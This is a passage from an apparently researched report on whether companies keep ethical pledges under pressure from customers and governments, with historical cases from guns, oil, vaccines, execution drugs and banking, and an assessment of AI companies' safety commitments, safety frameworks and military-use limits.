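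Apptopia's *Gen AI Chatbots* (2026), a monthly series from another measurement firm, tracks how daily US users divide among the leading chatbot apps.

| Month in 2026 | Claude's share | ChatGPT's share |
|---|---|---|
| January | 1.5% | 45.3% |
| February | About 4% | 42% |
| March | 10% | 38.7% |
| April | 13.1% | 38.1% |

Claude kept its gain after the news coverage faded, and by June Apptopia put its share at roughly 17 per cent. The dispute probably contributed, but Claude was already growing. Anthropic had run Super Bowl adverts mocking OpenAI's decision to put advertising in ChatGPT, and Claude entered the App Store's top ten on 13 February. Its share more than doubled between January and February, before most of the dispute's effect could show.

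ChatGPT's losses are even harder to attribute to the Pentagon agreement. Its share fell by 3.3 percentage points in March, about the same as in February. Apptopia reports a drop from 57 to 42 per cent between August 2025 and February 2026, an average of 2.5 points a month. On that trend, the agreement accounts for less than one point of the March loss. The losses nearly stopped in April.

A company's share can also fall because rivals attract new users, without anyone leaving. Apptopia concluded in June that Claude was not taking ChatGPT's mobile users, although ChatGPT's daily US users had fallen by 12 per cent since the start of the year. Apptopia also reported that ChatGPT's share rose in June for the first time in eleven months, and still ranked it first in September.

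ChatGPT's worldwide business did not visibly suffer. It had more than a billion monthly users in June (Hale, 2026, *ChatGPT market share falls below 50% for first time*). In the third quarter it became the world's highest-earning app for the first time, and Claude ranked eighth, according to Sensor Tower figures reported in Taiwan (吳, 2026, *AI應用顛覆App市場生態 ChatGPT躍全球營收冠軍、手遊面臨挑戰*).

The gain for the company that refused is therefore clearer than the loss for the company that agreed, partly because ChatGPT was so much larger. Lee estimates that its mobile audience was 60 times Claude's. If Claude had doubled its audience entirely at ChatGPT's expense, ChatGPT would have lost less than 2 per cent of its users. In the United States, where the ratio was about ten to one in Apptopia's February figures, it would have lost about a tenth.

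New customers can partly make up for the contract a supplier gives up, so comparing the value of that contract with the damage from agreeing overstates the cost of refusing. But Claude stood out because OpenAI had signed. If every supplier had refused, users would have had no reason to switch to any of them.

### Staff, voters and business customers

Quitting a job in protest is a bigger sacrifice than switching chatbots, which takes minutes. Many more people signed letters than resigned. Engadget's *Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter in ‘solidarity’ with Anthropic* reported that the employees' letter, "We Will Not Be Divided", asked their leaders to "put aside their differences and stand together" in refusing the Pentagon's demands. The employees wanted the companies to jointly uphold the two limits that Anthropic had set.

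An early count by The Decoder listed 175 signatories to the open letter from Google and nearly 50 from OpenAI. Fortune put the total at nearly 900 by 10 March, and TechRadar's *Hundreds of Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter* later put it at nearly a thousand. More than 100 of Google's AI staff also wrote to the company's chief scientist, Jeff Dean, asking for the same limits. Over 30 people from the industry backed Anthropic in a court brief.

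The letter did not stop OpenAI from signing. By 10 March, Fortune could name only one person who had left OpenAI over the agreement, Caitlin Kalinowski, who had led its hardware and robotics work. That count is a minimum, since it misses anyone who left later or without giving a reason, and anyone who turned down a job offer. Still, nearly 900 signatures and one known resignation suggest that staff disapproval is common but that few people make large personal sacrifices over it.

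Polls show a similar gap between opinion and action. The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a US think tank, commissioned a survey of 1,976 adults on 25 February, two days before the contract ended. ITIF (2026) reports that 67 per cent of respondents thought technology companies had a responsibility to limit how customers use their products, even when the government disagrees, and 53 per cent supported a company's right to rule out uses such as domestic surveillance and autonomous weapons. But 56 per cent had heard little or nothing about the dispute. Among Republicans who had heard of it, 44 per cent thought the government's action was necessary for national security and 39 per cent called it overreach.

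Change Research's *Voter Views on AI Companies and Military Use* (2026) surveyed 1,541 registered voters between 8 and 12 March. Nearly half sided with Anthropic over Hegseth. Support for the company therefore lasted through the first two weeks. The two polls used different questions and sampled different groups, so comparing them cannot show whether support grew or shrank.

No comparable count exists for business customers. Apptopia noted in June that Claude had a much larger share of the business market than of consumer phones, but it already had that advantage before the dispute. Companies that have built software around a model usually cannot replace it quickly. Some may prefer a supplier that keeps its word, since they depend on its terms too. Others sell to the Pentagon and would lose business by staying with a supplier blacklisted for keeping its pledge. Total revenue doesn't show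 which group is larger, because it also depends on how good a company's models are.

### When reputation deters a company from giving way

The climate targets show that breaking a clear promise does not always damage a company's reputation. Each target had a number and a date, but few people noticed when companies missed them. OpenAI's agreement made front-page news, but outsiders could dispute whether the company had given way, because it said it had secured the safeguards Anthropic wanted. People who accepted that claim had no reason to punish OpenAI.

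People who object must also be able to leave and have somewhere to go, which is hard for someone living beside a chemical plant. A ChatGPT user could install Claude, whose maker had just lost a contract over the same two limits. ChatGPT still lost only a little ground, even though the breach was visible and the alternative was free to try. This is only one case, but it suggests that for a company of OpenAI's size, consumer anger alone would rarely outweigh a large government order.

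Even that small penalty disappears if every supplier accepts "any lawful use" terms, because disappointed customers then have no rival to switch to.

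## Case histories from guns, oil, medicine and banking

Most of ChatGPT's users stayed after OpenAI signed its agreement with the Pentagon. The American gun maker Smith & Wesson fared much worse in 2000, losing more than a third of its sales within a year as customers punished it for making a safety promise rather than breaking one. Enough time has passed in that case and four others to see what happened to both the promise and the activity the companies had promised to limit.

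### Smith & Wesson and the gun owners

By early 2000 Smith & Wesson faced more than 30 lawsuits, many from cities that wanted gun makers to pay the costs of shootings. The Clinton administration had threatened to support another, on behalf of about 3,200 public housing authorities. According to *The Smith & Wesson Agreement*, a history by the campaign group Smoking Gun, federal officials called five manufacturers to propose a settlement. Only Smith & Wesson's chief executive, Ed Shultz, agreed to talk, and he insisted on secrecy.

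Smith & Wesson signed the agreement on 17 March 2000. The U.S. Treasury Department's *Clinton Administration and State and Local Governments Reach Breakthrough Gun Safety Agreement* lists the terms. The company would fit locks to all its guns and, within three years, design every new model so that only an authorised person could fire it. Shops that carried its guns could not sell one until the buyer had passed a background check, and a customer who bought several could take only one home and had to wait two weeks for the rest. A five-member commission could report dealers that broke the rules, and the company could then stop supplying them. The original agreement also let police forces and the military buy guns without the new safety features if they certified a need.

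In return, the cities and counties that signed promised to drop their lawsuits. Federal officials promised to ask police forces to give the company special consideration when they ordered guns, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Start-Up Acquires Smith & Wesson* (2001).

Consumers mattered more to Smith & Wesson than police forces did. The company's *Form 10-KSB* (2002), its annual report to investors, shows that about 65 per cent of its handguns went to American consumers through shops and about 15 per cent to law enforcement. No single shopper had power over the company, but the National Rifle Association (NRA), the main gun owners' lobby, organised a boycott and called the agreement the "Smith & Wesson Sellout". The NRA also told dealers that the rules would cover every gun in the store, whoever made it. A dealer who believed this could either change how the whole shop did business or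 drop one brand, and a number of dealers dropped Smith & Wesson.

No other manufacturer signed. Glock had joined the talks in February and left in early March. After the announcement it considered signing because it feared losing police contracts, but it refused within days. Andrew Cuomo, who led the negotiations as housing secretary, later wrote that the other companies expected George W. Bush to win the presidency and protect them from lawsuits, so they decided to wait.

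Smith & Wesson's sales fell 37 per cent, from $112.0 million in the year to April 2000 to $70.7 million in the year to April 2001, according to audited accounts in a filing by Saf-T-Hammer (2001), which later bought the company. The net loss grew from $0.2 million to $57.6 million. Half of the later loss came from a $29 million reduction in the book value of the business, but even without it the company would have lost $19 million on its operations, after making $3.4 million the year before.

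The boycott did not cause all of this, since sales had already been falling by about 6 per cent a year from a record $150 million in 1995. At that rate, they would have fallen by about $6 million in the year after the agreement, but they fell by $41 million. Police forces bought roughly $9 million worth of guns in the year to April 2002, so even doubling their orders would have replaced only about a fifth of the lost sales.

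Shultz had lost his job by September 2000. In May 2001 Tomkins, the British owner of Smith & Wesson, sold the company for $15 million, and the buyer also took on a $30 million debt to Tomkins. Tomkins had paid more than $100 million for it in 1987. The Los Angeles Times attributed the low sale price to lawsuits as well as the boycott, so the loss in value can't be attributed to the boycott alone.

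The agreement had a signed text, an oversight commission and penalties for dealers, which is more enforcement than any AI company's pledge has, but nobody enforced it. Of the nine cities and counties that had both signed the agreement and sued the company, none had dropped its suit by July 2002. Under its new owner, the company argued that it was not bound because it had received nothing in return, and the Bush administration told it informally that the government would not enforce the terms. By then about 28 states had passed laws against such suits, and Congress gave gun makers broad protection in 2005. The Federal Trade Commission investigated whether the rest of the industry had organised the dealers' boycott, but IndustryWeek's *U.S. Regulators Call Off Antitrust Probe Of Gun Industry* (2005) reports that the agency found too little evidence to act.

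Dealers never had to follow the new sales rules, so guns went on reaching buyers much as before. The agreement's safety devices fared better. The new owner made gun locks and offered them on some Smith & Wesson models. The company also kept working on a smart gun. It spent $1.9 million on research in the year to April 2002, and a federal research agency repaid $1.3 million of that for the smart gun work.

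### BP and Angola's state oil company

In February 2001 BP promised to publish what it paid to the government of Angola, which was then fighting a civil war. About 87 per cent of the state's income came from oil, and roughly $1 billion, a third of that income, seemed to have gone missing in 2001, according to Pambazuka News' *Angola's missing millions*. The campaign group Global Witness had been pressing oil companies to open their books. Richard Olver, a BP managing director, wrote to the group that every year BP would publish its production from each area, its total taxes and its payments to Sonangol, the state oil company. He also pointed out that BP's accounts already showed a "signature bonus" of $111.7 million, a one-off fee for the right to explore one offshore area. Human Rights Watch noted that BP did not say when the rest would appear or in what format.

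Sonangol was BP's partner, not its customer, but it had more power over BP than most customers have over a supplier, because no company could drill in Angola without its agreement. When BP publicly promised to disclose information that Sonangol wanted kept secret, Sonangol sent a letter that Pambazuka News describes as "full of veiled threats" and accused BP of breaching its contract. The public had no way to enforce BP's promise, but Sonangol could go to court over the contract or withdraw its cooperation.

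No other oil company made the same promise. A later press account, carried by the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre, described foreign oil companies as "wary of sticking their necks out". By staying silent, they avoided Sonangol's anger, and any of them could hope to win the next exploration area if BP fell out of favour.

BP kept its place in Angola, but the evidence on whether it kept its promise is mixed. Although the same press account refers to BP making "a full accounting" of its Angolan business, Global Witness (2012) was still calling for BP and other oil companies to disclose their payments fully eleven years later. BP had once promised more openness than the law required, but by then it and other companies were arguing for exemptions from new disclosure laws for particular countries, such as Angola, and Global Witness urged them to stop.

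Campaigners concluded that one company could not publish its payments to governments alone. Global Witness' *All the Presidents' Men* (2002) called on all oil companies to publish what they paid. Later that year the British prime minister, Tony Blair, announced the Extractive Industries Transparency Initiative (EITI). When a government joins, every oil and mining company in the country has to report its payments, the government reports what it received, and an independent administrator compares the figures. A host government has no reason to punish one company for disclosing what it requires all of them to disclose.

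The initiative fixed the weakness in BP's position but created another, because membership is voluntary and governments with more to hide have less reason to join. Angola stayed out until 2022. The United States in 2010 and the European Union in 2013 instead passed laws requiring oil companies under their jurisdiction to report payments wherever they operate. BP and others had wanted exemptions from these laws.

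Angola's oil payments remained secretive after BP's promise. In November 2003 a partner in another offshore area told Human Rights Watch about a bonus of around $500 million, and the government had still not fully disclosed its amount or use. In 2004 ChevronTexaco paid a $210 million bonus to extend its rights, which observers welcomed as a good precedent, but even a forensic accountant would have struggled to trace the money. By 2012 Global Witness was asking Angola to explain a $35 billion discrepancy in its national accounts.

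### Vaccine makers before an election

On 8 September 2020, eight weeks before a US presidential election, nine drug companies jointly pledged to seek approval or faster emergency authorisation for a Covid-19 vaccine only after it had proved safe and effective in a Phase 3 trial. These large final trials compare a vaccine with a placebo in tens of thousands of people. In the text, which Pfizer published, the companies also committed to high ethical standards and sound science. President Trump had suggested that a vaccine might be ready by polling day, and at the end of August the head of the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), the US medicines regulator, had said that it might authorise one before the final trials ended. Dyer, in *Covid-19*, reports that the leaders of seven drug companies had already responded with an open letter about political considerations.

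The US government was a very large customer, having agreed in July to pay Pfizer and its partner BioNTech $1.95 billion for 100 million doses. But it would pay only for doses that the FDA had authorised, so a company that applied early would earn nothing if the regulator refused. Payment therefore depended on the government's scientific staff, who could insist on evidence, as well as its political leaders, who wanted speed.

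The signatories included all the companies closest to a vaccine for the US market, so the government had no substitute unless it was prepared to authorise a foreign vaccine. The pledge was also easy for each company to keep as long as the others did, because if one rushed out a vaccine that hurt people, the public might refuse all nine companies' vaccines. Mezher (2020), in *Drugmakers, FDA try to build public confidence in COVID vaccine decisions*, describes the companies and the FDA trying to reassure the public on the same day. Health Policy Watch's *Nine Biopharma Companies Sign Pledge* reported the signing alongside news that AstraZeneca had just paused its late-stage trial because a participant had fallen ill.

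The pledge did not specify how long a company had to watch for side effects, so a company could have kept its word and applied with a few weeks of safety data. In October the FDA asked for a median of at least two months of follow-up after the final dose, meaning that at least half the participants had to have been observed for that long. White House officials had delayed the guidance, and Trump complained in public that it would push a vaccine past the election, which it did. Pfizer and BioNTech announced their results on 9 November, six days after the vote, and applied on 20 November, once they had the two months of data. The FDA authorised the vaccine on 11 December.

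The companies kept the pledge, but it is hard to say how much it mattered. Without it, they would still have faced a sceptical regulator, and after October an early application would have had little chance. Despite the pressure, no official is known to have asked any signatory to apply without Phase 3 results. The pledge's most likely effect was on the FDA, which could set a strict standard knowing that the companies had publicly accepted most of it.

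Russia and China used vaccines without waiting for such trials. Russia had registered one in August after testing it on fewer than 100 people, and China was giving unproven vaccines to soldiers and some groups of workers. Both countries had manufacturers that had not signed the pledge.

### Drug makers and the death penalty

Most US states with the death penalty use lethal injection, and until 2011 they relied on the anaesthetic sodium thiopental. Its only US manufacturer, Hospira, objected to its use in executions. Hospira planned to produce the drug in Italy, where the authorities wanted a guarantee that none would be used for that purpose. According to Pharmaceutical Processing World, the company could not promise to control the drug through to its final user, so it stopped making it. Hospitals lost the supply as well as prisons.

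Several states switched to pentobarbital for executions, a sedative that doctors use to treat seizures. Lundbeck, a Danish firm, was the only company with a US licence for the injectable form. It wrote to prisons in 11 states and asked them to stop using the drug in executions. Death Penalty Information Center's *Sole Provider of New Drug for U.S. Executions Faces Ethical Dilemma* (2025) records that no prison replied and that more states adopted the drug. Lundbeck opposed the use of its medicine in executions but did not want to deprive patients of it. The Center for Public Integrity later counted 16 states whose governors and prison departments had received a letter.

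In July 2011 Lundbeck changed how it sold pentobarbital. According to its announcement in Nessuno tocchi Caino's *Lundbeck overhauls pentobarbital distribution program to restrict misuse* (2011), a single specialist pharmacy would send the drug directly to approved buyers and refuse prisons in states that were carrying out lethal injections. Bioscience Technology's *Danes restrict use of death penalty drug* (2011) adds that Lundbeck would approve each order and that buyers had to sign a promise not to resell the drug to prisons. When Lundbeck sold the product to Akorn later that year, it made the ban on use in executions a condition of the sale.

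The prisons had almost no commercial leverage. An execution uses a few grams of a drug that hospitals buy routinely, so Lundbeck lost almost nothing by refusing, while continuing to supply the prisons risked its reputation among doctors and in Europe. The new system took the decision away from the prisons, so it worked better than the letters, which failed because they relied on the prisons' restraint.

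Other companies refused too, usually one at a time. The European Union made these refusals harder to reverse in December 2011, when it began requiring exporters to obtain a licence before shipping thiopental, pentobarbital and similar drugs that could be used to execute people. American prisons could no longer get around a refusal by offering a higher price or finding a less scrupulous European manufacturer. In 2016 Pfizer, which had bought Hospira, put similar controls on its own products, and by then few large manufacturers were still willing to sell drugs for executions.

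The refusals held, but they did not end executions. States first used up the drugs they had, and most would not disclose how much was left, citing security. Then they turned to compounding pharmacies, small businesses that mix drugs to order under lighter regulation than manufacturers face. These pharmacies also had reputations to protect, but a customer that can offer secrecy can usually find a seller, and several states passed secrecy laws. Georgia, for example, made its suppliers' identities a state secret in 2013.

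States also changed their methods. Some replaced pentobarbital with midazolam, a weaker sedative. In 2014, Oklahoma used midazolam in the execution of Clayton Lockett, who died 43 minutes after it began. Alabama first used nitrogen gas in 2024, and South Carolina used a firing squad in 2025. The United States executed 43 people in 2011, 11 in 2021 and more than 40 in 2025. The decline had several causes, including the pandemic, and the drug shortage cannot explain the later increase.

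Ohio has executed nobody since 2018. Its governor, Mike DeWine, has repeatedly postponed executions, partly for fear that manufacturers would stop selling medicines to other state agencies. The suppliers had leverage there because the state needed their other products. In other states, manufacturers' refusals to supply drugs for executions caused delays, raised costs, and pushed states towards less tested drugs and methods. An opponent of the death penalty might count the delays as a success but the botched executions as a harm.

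An AI supplier that runs its model on its own servers avoids one of Lundbeck's problems, because its customer cannot stockpile the product. A supplier that hands over a copy of the model, as some military customers require, has the same problem as a drug company whose product is already in the prison's storeroom.

### Banks, Texas and Washington

In March 2018, a month after a gunman killed 17 people at a school in Parkland, Florida, Citi, one of the largest US banks, announced a policy on firearms. Shops that sold guns could become clients only if they required a completed background check, placed restrictions on sales to people under 21 and did not sell certain accessories and large magazines. The bank stressed that it respected the rights of people who used guns for recreation. Other large banks limited their lending to makers of military-style rifles.

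Texas responded in 2021 with two laws that barred cities, school districts and other public bodies from most contracts with companies that "boycott" fossil fuel producers or "discriminate" against the gun industry. Banks earn money from these bodies by underwriting their bonds, which means buying new bonds and reselling them to investors. As a customer, Texas was demanding that banks drop a rule about how they treated other clients, which goes further than asking for an exemption for itself.

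Five of the largest underwriters, including Citi, left the Texas market. In *Gas, Guns, and Governments*, Garrett and Ivanov (2023) found that borrowers that had relied on those banks faced more uncertainty and paid more to borrow after the laws passed. The banks had made just over a quarter of all competitive bids in the state, according to a summary for Brookings. Without them, some borrowers stopped holding auctions and negotiated with a single bank instead, which tends to cost more. Garrett and Ivanov estimate that Texas borrowers will pay an extra $300 million to $500 million in interest on the $31.8 billion they borrowed in the first eight months, or 0.9 to 1.6 cents for each dollar borrowed.

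These figures measure what a customer pays to punish its suppliers, which studies of pledges seldom measure. The cost fell on taxpayers in towns and school districts that had no part in passing the laws, which may be why the state tolerated it. Daniel Garrett told New Hampshire Public Radio (2022) that the banks thought their policies were "worth leaving Texas over". In August 2022 the state went further and banned ten financial firms, including the asset manager BlackRock, for doing too little to support the fossil fuel industry.

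Citi dropped its policy in June 2025, after seven years. Citi said many retailers had been following the practices it recommended, and presented the change as part of its commitment to serve all clients fairly. It also cited concerns about "fair access" to banking, and recent executive orders and federal legislation on the subject. Banking Dive suggested the change could be read as a concession to conservatives who accused big banks of turning away right-wing clients.

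Citi depended far more on the federal government than on Texas. Texas could take away one part of its bond business, while the federal government supervises the whole bank, decides which mergers it can make, and can fine it. Changes in public opinion and in the bank's leadership may also have contributed, and one company's history is not enough to separate these causes.

The banks' joint climate promise ended in the same year. The Net-Zero Banking Alliance, which a United Nations agency helped to set up in 2021, asked members to cut the emissions they financed through loans and investments to net zero by 2050. It had nearly 150 members at its peak, according to TerraDaily's *UN-backed climate banking alliance ceases operations* (2025). Trump won the presidential election in November 2024, and by early January the six largest US banks had left. Some US lawmakers had alleged that membership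 broke antitrust law. The departures then spread to Canada and beyond, according to ESG Dive (2025).

In August 2025 the alliance's steering group asked the remaining members to vote on replacing it with guidelines that any bank could follow. UNEP FI (2025), the UN body behind the alliance, presented the change as the best way to keep supporting banks. The members agreed, and the alliance closed immediately in October. Its guidance on setting targets is still available, according to Insurance Journal (2025). Wells Fargo had dropped its net-zero target about two months after leaving the alliance.

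The alliance collapsed much as the models of shared pledges predict for a large group with no penalty for leaving. Once the largest banks had left, the rest could no longer expect the pledge to change global lending much, and staying exposed them to the same political attacks.

Neither promise cut off the businesses it was aimed at, because gun shops and oil producers found other lenders. Texas towns also found other banks to sell their bonds.

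### The five cases compared

| Promise and result | Enforcement | Coalition | Reputational stake | Buyer dependence | Substitutes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smith & Wesson's safety agreement: abandoned | Contract and oversight commission, never used | None | High, but customers punished the promise itself | High: consumers bought about 65% of its handguns | Several rival gun makers |
| BP's promise to publish payments: weakened | None for the promise; Sonangol could enforce its own contract | None | Modest: campaigners praised BP | High: Sonangol controlled access to the oil | Other oil companies |
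| Vaccine makers' pledge: held | FDA could refuse a vaccine | Nine leading developers | High: one bad vaccine could discredit them all | Moderate: the US was one of several large buyers | None that the FDA had authorised |
| Refusals to supply execution drugs: held | Signed undertakings, then EU export licences | Most large manufacturers, acting separately | Moderate: doctors and European opinion | Almost none | Compounding pharmacies and other methods |
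| Banks' gun and climate policies: held against Texas, dropped by 2025 | None | Nearly 150 banks on climate; separate policies on guns | Pressure from both sides | Low on Texas, high on the federal government | Smaller banks and other lenders |

The outcomes track most closely how much each company depended on the party pressuring it. Drug makers lost almost nothing by refusing to supply prisons, and the large banks could do without Texas, but Smith & Wesson needed gun owners and BP needed Sonangol. The banks are the most useful case because the same kind of company, with much the same policies, resisted one government and gave in when a more powerful one made the same complaint.

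A coalition's size mattered less than whether it included every supplier the customer could use. Nine vaccine makers were enough because the government could not use any other vaccine without FDA authorization. Nearly 150 banks were too few because borrowers had many lenders outside the alliance, and members could leave when they liked.

Execution drugs are the clearest example of how a refusal can hold while the practice continues. Even if every large manufacturer kept its promise, states could still execute prisoners, because they needed only one willing supplier or a method that required none. Refusing is enough for a company that only wants no part in an activity. To prevent the activity, the customer must also have no alternative, and in these cases only a regulator or a government ensured that.

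Five cases are too few to show how much each condition matters. The vaccine makers had strong enforcement, a complete coalition and a shared reputation, so we cannot tell which of these they needed to succeed. The kind of pressure also differed between cases. The prisons and Texas, like a customer seeking an exemption, asked for something that a supplier's policy ruled out. Sonangol was a partner that wanted secrecy, gun owners objected to a new limit, and the vaccine makers never received an open request.

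The cases are also included because they are unusually clear. Each has a dated promise, an identifiable opponent and a public quarrel. Historians would find little evidence of a company that quietly granted an exemption or a customer that quietly accepted a refusal. Cases with public quarrels probably over-represent stubborn companies and angry customers, so the share of promises that held in these five cases does not show how often promises hold in general.

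## How well AI companies have kept their pledges

Banks kept their limits on gun sellers until the federal government turned against them. AI companies have a shorter record, but researchers have checked in some detail whether they kept their promises to the White House and at the Seoul summit. Years before the Pentagon's demands of 2026, several technology companies had also limited how armies and police forces could use their products. Most of those limits have since changed.

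### Scores on the White House commitments

Wang and colleagues scored the 16 companies that had signed the White House commitments by July 2024. They split the eight commitments into 30 indicators, each quoted from the text. The promise to research risks to society, for example, became four indicators, including whether the company protects children. A company scored 1 on an indicator if its own published documents showed that it had kept that part of the promise, and 0 otherwise. Two researchers separately scored every company on every indicator, using evidence up to the end of 2024. They agreed on 76 per cent of the 480 scores and settled the rest with their co-authors.

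The average company scored 53 per cent. OpenAI came first with 83 per cent, followed by Anthropic with 80 and Google with 77. Apple, the last to sign, scored 13 per cent.

| Commitment | Average score |
|---|---|
| Marking AI-generated content | 92% |
| Public reporting | 64% |
| Research on risks to society | 55% |
| Sharing information | 53% |
| Testing by internal and outside experts | 35% |
| Addressing large social problems | 35% |
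| Rewarding outsiders who report flaws | 34% |
| Protecting model weights | 17% or 23% |

The last row has two figures because Wang and colleagues score Palantir, a data-analysis company, at zero in one place and 100 per cent in another. Whichever score is correct, at least ten of the 16 companies published no evidence that they protected their model weights in the ways they had promised.

The top score is less impressive than it looks. Many companies received full credit for marking AI-generated audio and images because they generated neither. Four of the 30 indicators concern this, so a company could gain 13 percentage points for a promise that did not apply to it.

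A low score may mean that a company did the work without disclosing it. Only one of the eight commitments required companies to publish anything, and companies have good reason not to describe their security in detail. The scoring can also be too generous, because the researchers gave credit for a helpful step even when the company also undermined it. Meta earned the child-protection point for its partnerships with child-safety groups, although the encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of child sexual exploitation.

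The scores are also not evidence that the pledge changed anyone's behaviour. The seven companies that signed first averaged 69 per cent, and the eight that signed two months later averaged 45 per cent. Wang and colleagues suggest that the first group's business already fitted the commitments better. The same self-selection problem complicated the chemical studies. The only indicator that every company met for its flagship model was reporting what the model can do. Companies have a commercial reason to advertise this, so they did best where the promise matched their interests, as chemical companies did with accidents.

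### What the Seoul signatories published

Twenty companies have signed the Seoul commitments, four of them after the summit, according to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*. Each promised to publish a safety framework by the next summit, in February 2025. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) reports that eight of the 20 had still not done so, including all three Chinese signatories.

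The most recent check, the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), covers nine companies, seven of which had pledged at Seoul to publish safety frameworks. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI had done so by June 2026. France's Mistral and China's Z.ai still had not, more than a year after the deadline, and nobody had penalised them.

A published framework may still commit a company to little. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) scored 12 frameworks against 65 criteria drawn from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. A company that adopted the best practice of each of its peers would score 54 per cent, three times the median of about 18 per cent. They also found the commitments so vague that outsiders would struggle to predict a company's decisions or tell whether it had kept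 its word.

Seven outside experts graded the companies on 37 indicators for the institute's index. No company earned more than a C+ overall. On safety frameworks alone, Anthropic received a B-, OpenAI a C+, Google DeepMind a C and Meta a C-. The experts objected that few frameworks state in numbers what evidence would trigger stronger safeguards.

The reviewers also criticised the frameworks for leaving the final decision with executives. A large customer would take its request to those same executives. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* lets the company's leaders reject its internal safety group's recommendations, although a board committee oversees those decisions. The reviewers could not tell which internal body at Google DeepMind could stop a release without the executives' agreement.

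These grades are expert opinions. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) notes that the institute has long campaigned on catastrophic AI risk and that several panel members share its concerns. Mistral told Axios that the method penalises companies that release their model weights and leave safety controls to the customer. Four of the nine companies did not answer the institute's survey, and the institute had to assume that official company reports were true. The basic finding about which companies have published a framework does not depend on the panel's judgement.

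### Clauses that depend on competitors

In April 2025 OpenAI added a clause to its framework saying it may relax its own requirements if a rival releases a high-risk system "without comparable safeguards". It promised first to confirm that the danger had really changed, to announce the adjustment, to check that it did not meaningfully increase the risk of severe harm, and to keep its safeguards stronger than the rival's. Fortune (2025) reported that the clause drew immediate criticism.

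There are two arguments for a clause that lets a company loosen its pledge when a rival is less careful. If criminals can already get help with a biological weapon from one company's model, another company that refuses to help them protects few people and loses customers. A pledge without such a clause might also collapse altogether when a careless rival appeared, whereas a flexible one could survive in a weaker form. In Rotemberg and Saloner's model, price cartels survive booms in a similar way, by settling for a lower price that members are less tempted to undercut.

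However, the company that wants to relax its safeguards also judges whether its rival's are comparable. If several companies have the same clause, one careless release can loosen all their safeguards. OpenAI's promise to stay stricter than the rival would slow this process, but companies would still measure their safeguards against those of the least careful one. The institute's panel concluded that such conditions encourage a race to the bottom.

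The institute's reviewers also found that Google DeepMind had in effect abandoned the pause commitments in earlier versions of its framework, and that Meta had weakened its own. By mid-2026 Anthropic and OpenAI had both endorsed the option of slowing or pausing frontier development, but only if well-resourced companies in several countries, including China, stopped at the same time on terms that everyone could verify.

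### Anthropic's revised Responsible Scaling Policy

Anthropic's first Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP) contained the clearest unilateral promise in the industry. It sorted models by how dangerous their capabilities were and specified the protections each level required. According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, the company committed to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate protections in place before reaching the next level. Even then, Anthropic warned in the policy that it might revise key commitments if other developers did not adopt similar ones.

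The policy affected the company's conduct. In May 2025 Anthropic activated its third level of protection, which includes software that blocks requests for help with chemical and biological weapons, and Anthropic (2026) says the policy pushed it to build these protections. In a review of the first year, Anthropic (2026) also admitted small lapses. It finished one set of safety tests three days late, and some tests left out basic techniques for drawing out a model's full abilities.

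Anthropic also narrowed the security standard for the third level shortly before it had to meet it, in the same month that it activated the level. The standard no longer required Anthropic to stop sophisticated insiders from stealing a model. Anthropic reasoned that theft by the few employees capable of it would not greatly affect the dangers in question. Rost notes that no outside body could object to the change or demand a justification.

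The rewrite of 24 February 2026 went much further. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), version 3.0, separates what the company will do whatever its rivals do from what it thinks the whole industry should do. The stricter measures are now mostly in the second group, and Anthropic states that it "cannot commit to following them unilaterally". It promises to delay a model in only two situations, both of which concern models powerful enough to compress two years of AI progress into one:

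- Anthropic has such a model, or soon will, and has clear evidence that no competitor is close. It will then delay until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead.
- Anthropic has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or about to have one, can make that argument. It will then delay until its own protections are at least as good as theirs.

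Neither promise applies if even one competitor close to the frontier has weak protections. That is probably the most likely situation in a race among several companies, and the one where an unconditional pause would have hurt Anthropic most. An April update clarified that Anthropic remains free to pause whenever it thinks it should, but it would have that freedom without any policy.

Anthropic gave three reasons for the change. Tests had proved too ambiguous to show whether a model had crossed a threshold, which made them a poor way to persuade others to act. Governments had moved slowly, and US politics had turned towards competitiveness. No single company could provide some of the protections that later levels might need, such as security that could stop the most capable state hackers. Anthropic also argued that if careful developers paused while careless ones continued, the careless ones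 would set the pace and the world could end up less safe.

This is the shared-pledge problem from the economic models, but Anthropic acknowledged that the situation it feared had not yet arisen. It gave up the promise before the promise had forced it to pause, so the revision shows only how the company weighed a burden it expected but had not yet faced. The documents attribute the change to competition, politics and the difficulty of measuring risk, and do not mention a request from any customer.

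The new version added a requirement that Anthropic publish reports on the risks of its models every three to six months and submit some of them to outside reviewers, who can publish their disagreements. An outside firm will also check about once a year whether the company followed its own procedures, but not whether the results were safe. Responsible Care's auditors had the same limited task, and certification under that program made no measurable difference to emissions or accidents. The chief executive and the officer responsible for the policy can propose further changes, but the board must approve them after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an outside group that appoints some of the board's members.

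One of the institute's reviewers wrote that Anthropic's retreat had "undermined safety frameworks across the board". The panel still ranked Anthropic's framework first. Rival companies had made weaker promises, and some had already loosened them.

### Whether the pledges covered armies and police

Neither joint pledge limits military or police use. The White House text mentions national security as a subject for testing, such as whether a model could help someone build a biological weapon. Of its 16 signatories, 15 kept the promise to report inappropriate uses. But a company can keep that promise by publishing a list of forbidden uses, and later deleting an item from the list doesn't break it.

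A company could therefore score well on both pledges while dropping every limit on military work. The Future of Life Institute added military use to its index as a separate indicator only in 2026. It counts Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta as having reversed earlier bans between 2024 and 2026, while xAI and Mistral sought defence partnerships.

### Google after Project Maven

When Google bought the British AI laboratory DeepMind in 2014, the terms barred the use of DeepMind's technology in military and surveillance work. In 2017 Google itself became a subcontractor on Project Maven, a Pentagon programme that used AI to find and track objects in drone footage. The contract was worth less than $10 million, but people inside the company saw it as a way into larger defence work.

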